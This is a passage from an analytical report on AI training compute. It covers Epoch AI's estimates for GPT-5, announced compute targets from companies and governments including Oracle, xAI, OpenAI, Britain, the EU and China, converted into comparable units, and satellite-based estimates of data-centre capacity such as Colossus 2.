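This shows that OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it had more compute and could in principle have fully scaled up both pre-training and post-training. Epoch thinks it didn't have time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs high-quality tasks and data that take months to design. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training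 as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. OpenAI may also have wanted lower running costs, although it could have cut those by training a small model to imitate a large one.

Chips were scarce as well. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Finishing it in three months would take about 325,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's account supports Epoch's, but it is hardly independent, because its author had copy-edited the Epoch article and used it as a main source.

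Epoch estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, so the smaller final run did not mean that OpenAI needed fewer machines.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch's growth rate is based on the largest runs, so for this period it is a poor guide to the training compute of the models people considered most capable.

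In September 2025 Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Tripling it from there would double total training compute. Epoch expected developers to return to larger runs once the easy gains ran out, and OpenAI was adding computing capacity for them, including a large data centre in Abilene, Texas.

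Epoch was unsure of its prediction because developers might run short of pretraining data or good RL tasks, and because "training compute" was becoming hard to define. For example, if a large model writes the text that a smaller one learns from, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's training in the smaller one's total. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but without a published compute figure, the prediction is still untested.

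### The missing figures after early 2025

The data behind the fivefold trend become sparse after early 2025. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no compute estimate for o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its figures for Anthropic's Claude 4 models are speculative. Nearly every leading model since then has been a reasoning model, whose training compute can't be inferred from benchmarks. Estimates for these models therefore depend on leaks, remarks about cost and whatever developers disclose. A summary by Epoch AI that links to polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run.

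Calling a training run the "largest known" is a weak claim when the compute used for most candidates is unknown. If a closed model used more compute and nobody could estimate it, the measured trend would be too low. A line extended from 2025 would be too high if developers had instead kept their final runs small and used the rest of their compute for experiments and inference. The existing data cannot show which of these happened.

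Extending the trend from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026. You's forecast to Transformer in late 2025 was much lower, with no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP expected until 2027. Informal guesses for the closed flagship models of early 2026 are near 10^27 FLOP, but they are estimates of what a developer could have done with the power and chips it probably had, assuming about three months of training at 40% utilisation. It is not publicly known whether any developer made such a run.

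## Targets announced by companies and governments

Companies and governments have announced machines much larger than any known to have trained a model. A developer with sole use of the biggest cluster Oracle has advertised could, in principle, repeat GPT-4's training run in just over seven hours. Organisations use different units, so the table converts the main announcements to dense 16-bit exaFLOP/s, in which 1,000 exaFLOP/s is about a million H100e.

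Some targets are in gigawatts, which can be roughly converted to exaFLOP/s using the plans for OpenAI's Abilene site. Its planned 450,000 Blackwell GPUs, at 2.5 petaFLOP/s each, come to 1,125 exaFLOP/s on about 1.2 gigawatts. That is a little under 1,000 exaFLOP/s per gigawatt, which the table rounds to 1,000. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the figure is probably too low for sites that open late in the decade.

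| Claim | Announced | Precision | Dense 16-bit, exaFLOP/s | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 100 exaflops | June 2023 | 16-bit | About 100 | October 2024 | Dojo fell far short; NVIDIA chips supplied most of Tesla's capacity |
| China, 300 exaflops in total | October 2023 | Mixed, undisclosed | No sound conversion | 2025 | Almost certainly met |
| OpenAI's Stargate, 10 GW | January 2025 | None (power) | About 10,000 | 2029 | Under construction |
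| EU gigafactories, 100,000 chips each | February 2025 | None (chips) | About 250 each | None firm | Planned |
| UK, 420 "AI exaflops" | July 2025 | Probably 8-bit, sparse | About 105 | 2030 | Deadline ahead |
| xAI, 50 million H100e | July 2025 | 16-bit, dense | About 50,000 | July 2030 | About 3% in September 2026 |
| Oracle's Zettascale10, 16 zettaflops | October 2025 | 4-bit, sparse | 2,000 | Second half of 2026 | Full-size cluster not publicly confirmed |
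| Google's TPU 8t pod, 121 exaflops | 2026 | 4-bit | About 30 | None (product) | Product specification |
| NVIDIA's eight-rack Rubin pod, 28.8 exaflops | 2026 | 4-bit | About 2.3 | None (product) | Cloud firms began general sales of the racks in October 2026 |
| China, 9,800 exaflops for AI | September 2026 | 16-bit | 9,800 | 2030 | 2,592 at the end of September 2026 |

### Oracle's Zettascale10

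In October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a cluster design with a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s from up to 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which works out to 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU. Oracle's press release does not state a precision, but the per-GPU speed matches only one Blackwell figure. heise's *Zettascale10* identified it as the chip's 4-bit speed, and Briefly's *Oracle aims to bring another 18 zettaFLOPS online in 2H 2026* specified that it was the 4-bit speed with sparsity.

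Both versions of Blackwell reach 20 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit sparse numbers, so the total does not show which version Oracle meant. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* matched the total to the GB300. The version makes no difference to performance at 16 bits but a large difference at 64 bits, as the next table shows.

| Precision | Per GPU, petaFLOP/s | 800,000 GPUs, exaFLOP/s |
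|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 20 | 16,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 (GB200) or 15 (GB300) | 8,000 or 12,000 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| 64-bit | 0.04 (GB200) or 0.0014 (GB300) | 32 or 1.1 |

heise's figure for the 64-bit speed is 32 exaFLOP/s, which it notes would still beat every supercomputer on the TOP500 list by a wide margin. That holds for a cluster of GB200s. NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the later chip, which has a 64-bit peak of 1.39 teraFLOP/s in the specifications printed in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*. A cluster of 800,000 GB300s would therefore have a lower 64-bit peak than the fastest existing supercomputers, while being just as good for training at 16 bits.

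At 40% utilisation, a cluster rated at 2,000 exaFLOP/s would perform about 6.9×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 14 times the estimate for Grok 4. This assumes that one training job can use all 800,000 GPUs without losing efficiency, which nobody has demonstrated in public. Oracle's design keeps a cluster's buildings within a two-kilometre radius to reduce delays between chips. According to heise, the 16 zettaFLOP/s figure is simply the sum of the chips' speeds, and real performance depends partly on those delays.

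Oracle's "up to" figure describes the largest configuration it planned to offer customers. Abilene, the flagship site, accounts for 450,000 of the GPUs in heise's report, a little over half the maximum. Oracle claimed in its headline ten times the peak zettaflops, presumably compared with its first Zettascale cluster, from 2024. TechRadar's *Oracle has just unveiled the “largest AI supercomputer in the world”* gives that cluster's maximum as 131,072 GPUs, so the maximum number of chips rose only about sixfold.

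### Pods from Google and NVIDIA

Chip makers quote exaflops for pods, groups of racks that they design to work as a single system. These figures describe a product and don't indicate how many pods a customer has bought.

Google's 2026 training chip, the TPU 8t, has a peak speed of 12.6 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. A pod of 9,600 chips reaches 121 exaFLOP/s, and Google's network can connect about 134,000 chips for a total of 1.69 zettaFLOP/s. If the chip's speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, as is usual, the pod reaches about 30 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits and the 134,000 chips reach about 420. Google's largest connected system would then have roughly a fifth of the training speed of a full Zettascale10, compared with a tenth based on the advertised figures.

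NVIDIA's next chip after Blackwell is Rubin, with a 4-bit peak of 50 petaFLOP/s for inference. A pod of eight 72-GPU racks has 576 GPUs and a 4-bit peak of 28.8 exaFLOP/s. At 16 bits, NVIDIA lists only about 4 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which gives the pod about 2.3 exaFLOP/s on the scale used in this section's first table. From Blackwell to Rubin, the headline speed per GPU rises 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 petaFLOP/s, while the dense 16-bit speed rises 1.6-fold. Using Blackwell's eight-to-one ratio to convert Rubin's headline speed would therefore overestimate its 16-bit speed by more than half.

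### Musk's 50 million H100s

On 22 July 2025, Elon Musk posted that xAI aimed to have 50 million H100 equivalents online within five years. The post appears in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI's Colossus 1 Supercluster With 230k GPUs*. At 16-bit precision, the target is 5×10^22 FLOP/s, or 50,000 exaFLOP/s.

Tom's Hardware reported xAI's target as "50 ExaFLOPS", and so did TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs*. Both figures are too low by a factor of 1,000. Fifty exaFLOP/s takes only 50,000 H100s, and Tom's Hardware credited xAI's first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. The mistake didn't affect the article's estimates of how many newer chips would be needed, which start from the correct total.

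Those estimates also assume too high a chip speed. Tom's Hardware put the GB300's 16-bit speed at 4.8 petaFLOP/s, which is close to the sparse figure, and projected further doublings from there. At the dense speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s, 50 million H100e would take about 20 million GB300s instead of 10 million, and the chips alone would draw 28 gigawatts instead of 14.6. With Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s, the target would take about 12 million GPUs and 22 gigawatts, more than double the article's estimate.

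Musk repeated the goal in August 2025. On 25 September 2026, by which time xAI was part of SpaceX, he posted a count of his chips, which Heffernan quotes in *SpaceX*, an article for an investment news site. The post lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, and the 550,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. Together they make about 1.65 million H100e, or 3.3% of the goal after 14 of the 60 months. Musk also expected another 660,000 GB300s by late December. If they all arrived on time, the total would double to about 3.3 million H100e.

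Reaching 50 million H100e by July 2030 from there would require growth of about 2.2 times a year. SpaceX has recently grown faster than that. According to its quarterly report, which Heffernan cites, the rated power draw of its GPUs was 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. But it would have to sustain the slower rate from a much larger base, and the last doubling alone would mean adding about 25 million H100e.

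Musk has since said he is "highly confident" of building 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. That is about seven times the capacity SpaceX reported in June 2026. At Blackwell-era efficiency, it would add about 10 million H100e and bring SpaceX to roughly a quarter of the 2030 goal.

### OpenAI's gigawatts and dollars

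OpenAI usually states its goals in gigawatts or dollars. In January 2025 it launched Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with a target of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts over four years. By late October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion and more than 30 gigawatts. At the Blackwell rate, 10 gigawatts corresponds to about 10,000 exaFLOP/s and 30 gigawatts to about 30,000.

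OpenAI's dollar target then fell and rose again within a few months. In February 2026 the company told investors it was planning to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July this reportedly rose by 25% (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month put the figure at $856 billion, more than 40% above February's (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $1.4 trillion target from the previous autumn covered a longer period, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever reduced its plans for 2030.

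Converting these sums to exaFLOP/s is mostly guesswork. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said that a gigawatt of Rubin systems can earn the company up to $40 billion. At that price, $856 billion would buy about 21 gigawatts of servers and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. But OpenAI rents most of its machines, so a data centre that opens in 2029 adds only a year or two of rent to a budget ending in 2030. The budget also covers inference, which may well take most of the capacity.

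A lease is better evidence than a budget, but the size of the site it covers may still be unclear. Two reports published on 17 August 2026 appear to describe the same project at different sizes. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10 gigawatts, and *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives 8. One figure may be the power supply of the whole campus and the other the load of its computers. NVIDIA's restructured guarantee supports a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, which has considerably firmer backing than the rest of the campus. This phase would hold about 4,000 exaFLOP/s of Blackwell chips, twice a full Zettascale10.

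### Britain and Europe

The British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines, from about 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. Nearly all of the 21 comes from one machine in Bristol, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation. At the H100's peak speed for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, just under 4 petaFLOP/s, these chips total 21.6 exaFLOP/s, so the government is almost certainly using that measure. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, Isambard-AI's peak is 5.4 exaFLOP/s and the 2030 target is equivalent to about 105 exaFLOP/s.

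The government could also reach 420 exaFLOP/s with a lower 16-bit speed. If it bought Blackwell chips and counted their sparse 4-bit speed, 21,000 GPUs would be enough, with a dense 16-bit peak of about 53 exaFLOP/s. The dense 16-bit speed implied by the target could therefore vary by a factor of two unless the government keeps its current counting method.

With 105 exaFLOP/s, a single project could do about 3.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a little less than the estimate for Grok 3. A single project is unlikely to get that much computing power, because the resource is meant to be shared among university researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Its total speed is therefore a better guide to how many medium-sized projects Britain can support than to how large a model it can train.

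JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, is a supercomputer shared by researchers in many scientific fields. It has about 24,000 chips like those in Isambard-AI. It performs 1 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision and about 24 exaFLOP/s at dense 16-bit precision, although its advertised AI performance is around 90 exaFLOP/s. France is due to host another machine of this type, Alice Recoque, which has a target of at least 1 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision.

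In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five AI gigafactories, which are meant for training very large models and would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips ran at Blackwell speeds, one site would have a capacity of 250 exaFLOP/s, enough for about 8.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That would have been a frontier-scale training run in 2025, but one site would have only an eighth of the capacity of a full Zettascale10. Five sites together would have slightly less capacity than Colossus 2 had in September 2026.

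### What China's totals count

In October 2023, China set a target of more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from MIIT, the industry ministry that led the plan, also sets yearly goals for 2023 to 2025. But the 300-exaflop target counts ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers together, and Data Center Dynamics' *China's national computing plan targets 300 exaflops of compute* noted that the ministry had not disclosed its metric or method.

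Other Chinese documents give some idea of what the national total includes. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a state think tank, gives an earlier total of 135 exaflops. Its general-purpose part counts only servers, not personal computers or phones. Shenzhen's plan for 2024 and 2025 sets separate targets for general and "intelligent" computing, the Chinese term for AI capacity, and states the general target at 32-bit precision, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023).

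China had 280 exaflops of computing capacity at the end of 2024, including 90 of intelligent computing, according to ministry figures published by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later, officials reported 788 exaflops of intelligent computing alone. China's AI capacity is very unlikely to have grown almost ninefold in half a year. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the 788 figure as 16-bit, so the earlier figures probably used 32-bit speeds or another measure that gives AI chips much lower scores.

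This allows an indirect check of the 2025 target. China's AI capacity presumably grew in the first half of 2025, so one exaflop in the old series equaled at most 8.8 in the new one (788 divided by 90). The new series stood at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That equals at least 181 exaflops in the old series. With the 190 exaflops of other computing that China already had a year earlier, the total was probably 370 or more, well above the target of 300.

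The new series has since risen to 1,882 exaflops in March 2026, 2,185 in June and 2,592 at the end of September. The September figure is 146% higher than a year earlier, according to a government press conference reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a similar outside estimate of about 2.8 million H100e, or roughly 2,800 exaFLOP/s, based on the work Chinese AI systems do. A colleague's separate estimate was nearly identical. The agreement suggests the order of magnitude is right, but much of the estimate is uncertain. Legal purchases from foreign suppliers, the category in which ChinaTalk has most confidence, make up only about 460,000 H100e.

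#### The comparison with the TOP500

The March figure led to a widely repeated claim that China's computing power might be 6,000 times larger than public records suggest. The claim comes from a *South China Morning Post* article, which The Star republished as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The *Post* divided the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops by the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the TOP500, which must have been about 0.3 exaFLOP/s. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) also reports the ministry's figure.

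According to the article, the two numbers are not directly comparable, and the Chinese total would be an estimated 120 to 230 exaflops by the TOP500 standard. That estimate divides the Chinese total by 8 to 16. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, which supports the lower figure of 120 exaflops. Even that is probably too high, because the TOP500 uses measured speeds and chips designed mainly for AI often have little 64-bit hardware. Tesla once estimated that its cluster of 5,760 A100s would reach 81.6 petaFLOP/s by the TOP500 standard, while its 16-bit peak was 22 times higher, at 1.8 exaFLOP/s. China's total would be about 85 exaflops at this ratio and 30 at Blackwell's ratio of 62.

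The 6,000-fold gap also depended on how few machines China had submitted to the list. In June 2026 LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer, took first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s (Sun Yat-sen University, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, 2026). If the other Chinese entries still totaled about 0.3 exaFLOP/s, that one submission cut the ratio to under 900, even though the ministry's total had grown.

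#### How much of it could train a frontier model

In September 2026 the ministry set a new target of 9,800 exaflops of intelligent computing by 2030 (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026). China can reach it by growing about 37% a year from the September total, a quarter of the latest rate. A forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, described in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, exceeds the target, putting China at 10,524 exaflops in 2030. IDC has underestimated China's growth before. Tao reported its projection of 2,782 exaflops for 2028, which the official total had nearly reached by September 2026.

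A country's total computing capacity is a poor guide to the largest model anyone there could train, because a training run needs many chips in one place or in a few closely linked places. China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. The article also cites a Chinese official's forecast that inference will take 85% of AI capacity. If that is right for 2030, about 1,500 exaFLOP/s would remain nationwide for everything else, including training.

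The new plan also calls for clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). If each chip matched an H100, a cluster of that size could perform about 3.4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, close to the compute used to train Grok 3. Cluster size matters more for frontier training than the 9,800-exaflop total.

China already has some very large machines for shared use. Sugon 8000, which can hold more than 100,000 domestic chips, is to serve universities, companies and individual users through a national network. Global Times lists applications ranging from weather to crop breeding. A cluster in Zhengzhou with 60,000 domestic chips is also for scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). By the end of September, the state's platform for pooling computing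 power had gathered 362 exaflops, only 14% of the national total, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展*.

### Tesla's 100 exaflops

Dojo was a supercomputer that Tesla designed around its own chip, the D1, to train its driver-assistance software on video from its cars. In August 2020, Musk said it was about a year away. Tesla put it into production in the summer of 2023. In June 2023, the company published a chart showing 100 exaflops of capacity by October 2024, a date that has now passed. Tesla equated this capacity to about 300,000 A100s, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 94 exaFLOP/s, so its use of exaflops was fair by the standards of this field.

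Tesla's manufacturing rate should have raised doubts about whether it could build 100 ExaPODs by October 2024. An ExaPOD is a set of ten cabinets with about 1 exaFLOP/s, made of 120 "training tiles" with 25 D1 chips each. In autumn 2022, Tesla was assembling one tile a day. At that rate, 100 ExaPODs would have taken 33 years. Building them between July 2023 and October 2024 would have required about 26 tiles a day.

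Musk was calling Dojo "a long shot worth taking" by January 2024. That summer he expected it to have the capacity of about 8,000 H100s by the end of the year, around 8% of the original goal. Tesla disbanded the project in August 2025 and revived it in January 2026 with a new chip.

Yet Tesla's total computing power came much closer to the target. The 2023 chart covered all of the company's training machines, although many people read it as a target for Dojo. Musk told investors in April 2024 that Tesla had 35,000 H100s running and expected about 85,000 by the end of the year, or 84 exaFLOP/s. A forecast of Tesla's training capacity based on the target would therefore have been off by a few months in timing and perhaps a fifth in size, but a forecast that Tesla would become independent of NVIDIA would have been completely wrong.

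Musk's announcement for Colossus 2 turned out better. In July 2025 he said that the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would go online within weeks, and in September 2026 he said that all 550,000 were operating. The outcomes differed because xAI was ordering chips that NVIDIA already made in large numbers, whereas Tesla had to develop its own chip and the process for manufacturing it. On this limited record, a target based on a named product from an established supplier deserves more trust than one that depends on hardware nobody has yet mass-produced.

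### Money, contracts and permits

Most of these announcements do not legally oblige anyone to build anything. Oracle's press release for Zettascale10 says its product plans are "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Oracle was already taking orders, so customers may have had contracts with firmer terms, but the press release does not disclose them. Musk announced his target of 50 million H100e in a social media post. SpaceX's 1.4 gigawatt figure comes from a report to the US securities regulator, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

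Oracle announced on 27 October 2026 that it would expand further, to "multi-gigawatt scale", with Rubin systems. Nellis reports in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* that the companies disclosed no value and Oracle did not explain how it would pay. Two gigawatts would cost $80 billion at Huang's upper figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, which is most of the $90 to $95 billion Oracle plans in capital spending for the fiscal year. Oracle has said that its customers increasingly pay for the chips, so its ability to deliver depends partly on their finances. Oracle and Google Cloud began offering Rubin racks for general use in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs land in Oracle Cloud's multi-gigawatt deployment*.

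Large sums attached to a deal can also be conditional. In September 2025 NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. The letter never led to a binding agreement on those terms, and NVIDIA instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in early 2026. Lilly reports that NVIDIA has put $1.5 billion into SB Energy for the Ohio campus, in addition to its guarantee for the first phase. NVIDIA is taking a real financial risk, but its direct investment is small compared with the cost of 4.25 gigawatts of servers, which could be $170 billion at Huang's price.

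Even a signed lease may commit the parties to much less than its headline value. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or nearly $29.5 billion over 32 months. According to Heffernan, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so from then on only about three months' rent, or $2.8 billion, is committed at any time.

Government plans also leave room for changes and shortfalls. China's plan includes 3.8 trillion yuan of investment between 2026 and 2030 (about $534 billion at Exame's conversion), but that covers all information infrastructure, including networks. Britain and the EU have allocated public money for machines, but later governments can revise those budgets. A target for a national total also doesn't specify who should build what, so no particular organisation is accountable for a shortfall.

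Permits show that a company has a site and a way to power it, but companies sometimes build without them. In a July 2026 letter to Musk, Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in the US House of Representatives, stated that at least 16 gas turbines, with 105 megawatts of capacity, had been installed at Colossus 1 by June 2024 without any air permits (Pallone, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 2 has turbines for about 2.5 gigawatts, of which SpaceX may keep roughly 1.24 gigawatts in the long run. Mississippi is letting it run the rest until July 2027. SpaceX therefore has to replace the power from those turbines in the same year that Musk wants to add 10 gigawatts.

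## Capacity observed through satellite images, power records and chip sales

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much capacity a company has installed and compare it with what was announced. Most public estimates of this kind come from Epoch AI, whose database covered 99 AI data centres at the end of November 2026.

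### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes how analysts find sites through news reports, company statements or permits, and sometimes by searching satellite images of a whole county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

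The analysts then count the cooling units, identify their type and measure features such as the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity, which gives the power of the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power covers the chips, the rest of the servers and the network. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch normally estimates a facility's peak power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. A site's size in megawatts can therefore be correctly given as either its IT power or its peak facility power, which is up to 40% higher.

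At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts of cooling by the industry's standard conversion.

The next step needs the type of chip. Dividing IT power by the power each chip uses, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Epoch then calculates:

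H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit peak per chip ÷ 1.979 petaFLOP/s

The divisor is the H100's dense 8-bit peak. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit precision. The result is the same at 16 bits for any chip that, like the H100 and Blackwell, runs half as fast at that precision. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch assumes the owner installed whatever it was buying one quarter earlier.

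Based on product specifications, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

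Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch's model doesn't work on them. Using several sources for one site helps. For OpenAI's Abilene site, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

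Power records such as air-quality permits list the number and size of a site's generators, although the backup generators at the largest sites increasingly cover only part of the load. Order books can reveal capacity before there is anything on site to photograph. In 2025 SemiAnalysis traced xAI's plans through the order book of Solaris, a company that rents out gas turbines. xAI accounted for about 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts on order, while only about 460 megawatts was operating or under construction.

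### Colossus 2 and the first gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that, judging by satellite images, the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline of the construction, gives an even lower figure for the computers alone. The table adds Epoch's latest estimate and multiplies IT power by the usual factor of 1.4 to get facility power.

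| Date | IT power, MW | Whole facility, MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 239 | 335 | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 | 686 | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 | 1,324 | 1,112,000 |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,744 | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 2 passed 1 gigawatt of facility power, the more generous measure, between April and June, so the announcement was three to five months early. Its IT power was still about 946 megawatts in Epoch's September estimate. The date of the latest increase is unclear because Epoch's pages are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still lists 946 megawatts and ranks an Amazon site first, while the dashboard, updated a day earlier, already lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e.

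The 946-megawatt figure is also based on the company's own disclosure rather than on satellite images. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists three groups of chips at Colossus 2, with 210, 220 and more than 400 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch took this to mean server power and added 14% for networking and other equipment, raising the total from 830 to 946 megawatts. Its cooling model supported about 850 megawatts and its turbine count about 900. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from the commercial tracker Cleanview, lists about 1,300 megawatts of generation at Colossus 2, or roughly 930 megawatts of IT power after dividing by 1.4. The estimates from images and power equipment are thus within about 10% of the figure derived from the filing.

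By autumn the claims and the estimates had come together. Musk's September count, about 1.4 million H100e, lies between Epoch's June and November estimates.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth of these systems before Colossus 2 existed. The researchers collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, the TOP500 list and Epoch's records of AI models. A system qualified if it had AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the peak speed of the leading system when it opened. The researchers calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they started operating.

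| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 2.5× | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25 to 1.43 |

Company machines grew faster than average, at 2.7 times a year, and those of governments and universities more slowly, at 1.9.

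The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. These gaps matter less for the trend in the largest machines, because the researchers found about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The starting date may be a bigger problem, because several large scientific machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend line, and a series that began with them would show slower growth.

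The largest sites have so far grown faster than the trend of 2.5 times a year. Starting from the 200,000 chips of Colossus 1 in March 2025, that trend would have led to a site of about 950,000 H100e by the end of November 2026. Colossus 2 is about one and a half times that size. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record computing capacity of a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3 times a year. Better chips explain most of the difference.

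Even 3.3 times a year is slower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed required by the largest training runs grew 3.4 times a year, while the speed of the largest company machines grew 3.0 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Longer runs accounted for the rest of the growth in training compute.

The table below shows the five largest sites in Epoch's data by compute at the end of November 2026, with one Chinese site for comparison. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch's figures. The final column assumes that one training run uses the entire site for 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

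| Site | Owner | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per MW | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 5.0×10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 3.5×10^27 |
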